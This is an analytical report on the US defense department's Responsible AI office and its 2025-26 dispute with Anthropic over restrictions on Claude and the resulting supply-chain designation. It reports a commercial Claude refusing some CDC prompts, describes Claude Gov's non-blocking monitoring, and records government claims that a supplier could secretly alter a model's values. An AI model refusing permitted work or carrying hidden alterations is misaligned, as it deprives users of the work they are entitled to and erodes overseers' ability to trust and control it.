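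The office announced two "bias bounties" modeled on Hack the Pentagon. The first ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024 and invited the public to look for unknown risks in language models, beginning with open-source chatbots. Participants competed to produce examples of biased output that would matter in a military setting. A bounty can uncover faults the developers never thought of, but it cannot measure how common those faults are, because participants look for the worst cases.

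The office then worked with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that specialises in this kind of exercise, to test chatbots for military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. In January 2025 the office announced that they had made over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. It planned to use the results to build benchmark datasets for checking future products. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations the testers held or how serious each finding was. Still, clinicians are much more likely than software engineers to notice medical errors, such as a drug allergy missing from a summary.

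DefenseScoop reported in February 2024 that Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training and testing models, had received a one-year contract to develop a more systematic way of testing them. The company would work with military experts to write questions and good answers, and several layers of reviewers would check them. It would keep the set hidden from the models' developers, who could otherwise train their models on it. Officials could then score different models on the same questions.

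Scale AI also sells AI products to the military, including software for planning operations. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* objects more generally that industry leaders have taken on a greater role in testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake. The office needs outside expertise because few people in government have built these models, but it could reduce the conflict of interest by having its own staff choose the test questions and set the passing score.

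Under Radha Plumb, the office released a version of the Toolkit for generative AI that drew on some of what it had learned. This version added 33 tools and a short guide for deciding whether the technology suits the task.

### Autonomous weapons and the 2024 memorandum

The ethical principles matter more when a weapon can select and attack targets by itself. The January 2023 version of the department's Directive 3000.09 requires such weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". With some exceptions, chiefly for certain defensive systems, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The drone software would not need this review if it only pointed out vehicles and a person selected each target, but it might if engineers later connected it to a munition that could attack without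 further approval.

Under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve the projects. The office has no vote, but it helps projects prepare. The directive requires projects to show that they have plans for following the ethical principles and the Pathway, and the office suggests using the Toolkit as evidence. In 2024 Johnson and Hanna planned a version of the Toolkit for these reviews, and "mock reviews" to practise the paperwork. They hoped other policies would later adopt the same requirement. That would have given a voluntary process some force, because teams would have needed the evidence to get their projects approved.

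The office's place in this arrangement has become a little awkward because, since the 2025 realignment, it has reported to Emil Michael, one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. He can now ask its staff for advice more easily, but they are less independent of him and may have to question his decisions.

In October 2024, President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI gave the office more duties. The framework issued with it prohibited some uses, such as removing human control from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep an annual inventory. As the department's chief AI officer, the head of the office was to oversee this work and could waive some requirements in writing.

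Hegseth's January 2026 strategy required the office to make sure the department's existing AI guidance agreed with the strategy's directives, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). It also redefined Responsible AI to include using models without supplier restrictions on lawful military use.

### How well the system works

GAO published its review of Responsible AI on 14 October 2026. In February, the office had told GAO that components had reported 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. The Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to support all of them, had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. Officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

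The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are meant to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide project on AI risk. During those months, four components ran into problems that they thought collaboration could have eased. The council has resumed its meetings but still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

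Progress on the Pathway has also been slow. In April 2026, almost four years after Hicks approved it, the office's records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as incomplete.

GAO surveyed 10 components about one AI system each. All 10 had taken at least one step towards proper governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. Seven said they would monitor its output continuously after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. Four said none of their system's requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets.

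Those last two results are the most troubling, because the principles are supposed to affect the product through monitoring and requirements. But some of the systems were at an early stage, and GAO warned that 10 cases cannot represent the whole department. Components answered between June and August 2025, while the council was inactive or only just restarting. This was before Hegseth's new strategy, so their answers do not indicate whether that strategy has improved or worsened practice.

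GAO recommended that the office give the council a charter and deal with its shortage of Responsible AI staff. The department agreed to both in an email. NPR reported that it had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after GAO published the recommendations. The staffing promise is harder to trust, given what the office's officials had told GAO about filling the posts.

Hegseth has argued that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Pathway rests instead on the view that troops adopt AI faster when they have good reason to trust it. Both could be right about different systems. A long review may waste time for a tool that drafts routine letters, but rushing out a target-recognition model saves no time if soldiers switch it off after two bad mistakes. Johnson and Hanna wanted the Toolkit to track how Responsible AI affects mission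 success, which would give the department evidence on where the checks are worth the delay.

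## What did the 2025 frontier-AI contracts provide, and why did Anthropic's collapse?

In mid-2025 the office signed contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to bring their frontier models into the department's work. Within eight months the department had broken with Anthropic, which would not let it use its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A district court has set aside one designation, and an appeals court has upheld the other, which Anthropic is still fighting.

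### The four contracts

Each contract has a ceiling of $200 million. The office pays only for the work it orders, which can total far less, so the combined $800 million is a poor estimate of what the companies have earned.

Anthropic's two-year agreement was meant to "integrate and optimize AI capabilities" across the department, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The office used "other transaction agreements," which suit such a broad aim because neither side has to specify every product at the start. But with the work so loosely defined, the rules on what the military was allowed to do with the model mattered a great deal.

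### Claude Gov and its two limits

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's family of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms.

Anthropic restrains the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow certain principles, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and has customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has looser controls. Its monitoring software gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. By January 2026, the department's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The policy always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might identify a target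 and launch a strike by itself.

Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and no direct view of how the department used the model. If officials had broken the limits, the company would have had to hear about it from someone else and then complain.

Even when a contract allows a request, a model may refuse it because of its training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

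None of this had worried the department's security officials, who had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the two limits were in force.

### How the talks broke down

In fall 2025 the two sides began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael for three months.

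Hegseth made the department's position general policy on 9 January 2026, when his AI strategy ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order appeared in a passage on Responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The 2020 principles had used "Responsible AI" for duties the department placed on itself, such as testing its systems and being able to switch them off, and Hegseth's strategy extended the term to include keeping out suppliers' restrictions.

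Under such a clause, the remaining limits are the law and the department's own rules, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The department can rewrite those rules, so a supplier that accepts the clause also accepts any later version of them.

A military operation added to the mistrust. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad, which left him with "material doubts" about whether the company might disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record concerned the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and named Palantir as the contractor. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic did not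 object to that use.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the department had plenty of other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

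Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the department. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

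Anthropic and the department did not reach a deal. The department's Chief Information Officer gave components 180 days to remove Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

The fate of the 2025 agreement is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department cancelled its contracts with the company. But government lawyers later argued in California that agencies had not yet ended Anthropic's federal contracts. Lin attributed the lack of terminations to a preliminary injunction she had issued on 26 March.

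### The department's case

The department mainly argues that decisions about military force belong to elected officials, who make the laws that bind the military, choose how to use force within them, and answer to voters for the results. A supplier that adds its own limits takes over part of those decisions but answers only to its owners. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

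Limits that look clear in a contract can also be hard to apply in combat. The two sides might disagree, for instance, about whether a system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for a person's approval counts as lethal autonomous warfare. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander under attack may not have time to make that call.

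The department also had doubts about the model. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution" the company wrote. The department can't fully inspect what a model has learned, and a new version may refuse work that the old one did. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could even secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral views. The CDC's trouble with Claude was minor and apparently innocent, but it showed that a model's training could interfere with government work.

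The department believed that buying from another supplier would not have removed the whole risk, because Claude could still reach its systems through subcontractors. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the department on similar grounds, arguing that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

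### Anthropic's case

Anthropic agreed that the department, and not private companies, makes military decisions. Its objections were to two particular uses of its own product.

Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said the company based its proposed limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. The department knows far more about weapons and tests models itself, but Anthropic knows more about how it trained Claude.

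Anthropic's objection on surveillance was partly to the law itself. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people. Its staff could never read them all, but a model could combine them into a profile of each person. A promise to obey the law gives little protection against this if the law doesn't cover it. Someone who shares the department's view could reply that Congress should close the gap, and that a company should not do so by contract. Anthropic could answer that, until then, it is free not to sell a service it considers dangerous.

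Anthropic also denied that it could interfere with an operation. It cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. It has to train a new model to replace one, and the department and outside cloud providers test the new model before anyone uses it. The government produced no evidence against this in California, and its lawyers eventually said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

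Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that it was free to switch. The courts therefore had to decide whether the department could exclude Anthropic as a security risk, a narrower question than who should control military AI.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Challenges under the 2018 law can go only to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic took its other claims to the district court in California.

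| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

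Lin held that the 2010 law is aimed at hidden attacks, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not one. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The department's rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

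She concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael's "very close" email was hard to reconcile with his memo, which called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The government also later worked with the company on Mythos, a newer model. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was beginning to use it.

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The company lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as some claims against individual agencies.

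The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. They read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever their intentions.

Anthropic's argument that it had no off switch did not persuade them, because the company shapes each new version of Claude and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's use of the model. They considered any failure to give advance notice harmless, because Anthropic later received the department's reasons, responded to them and still lost.

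Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the 2010 law. The laws' different wording explains much of the split, but the judges demanded very different amounts of evidence that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, a finding both laws require. They also disagreed about why the department had acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy on AI safety.

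There is evidence for both accounts of the motive. Hegseth's ultimatum required Anthropic to accept a clause, not to stop talking publicly, which supports the D.C. Circuit's account. But Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons that the risk had grown, which supports Lin's. Lin was also ruling on the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which are much harder to explain as responses to a contract dispute.

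Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's decision. Bot Mutiny reports that she read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On that reading, it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, but Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to give the Secretary what he wanted or risk the same designation.

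Her reading fits the list of verbs better. The majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, having written "an adversary" in 2010. That change suggests a wider range of culprits, but it is weaker evidence of what they have to do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own statements suggested that it had other threats in mind. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what might count as a risk.

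### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without any sign of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with precedent.

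The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Until the court acts, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

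### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a new deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" for the models. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information later published, but he was writing about a direct competitor on the day his own company and the Pentagon broke with each other.

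Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services, so Google and xAI presumably had to accept the "any lawful use" clause too. The department first demanded those terms from Anthropic for GenAI.mil, a site that now offers all three companies' models. The clause alone does not settle what happens when a model refuses a lawful request, or whether a supplier may build in safeguards that block such requests.

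Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) also describes wider tension in late 2025 between the department and AI developers over how far it could use their systems.

A supplier that signs the clause gives up its contractual veto, but OpenAI, Google and xAI still decide how to train their next models. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department therefore faces much the same technical uncertainty with its remaining suppliers and must rely on its own testing to find out what each new version will refuse to do.
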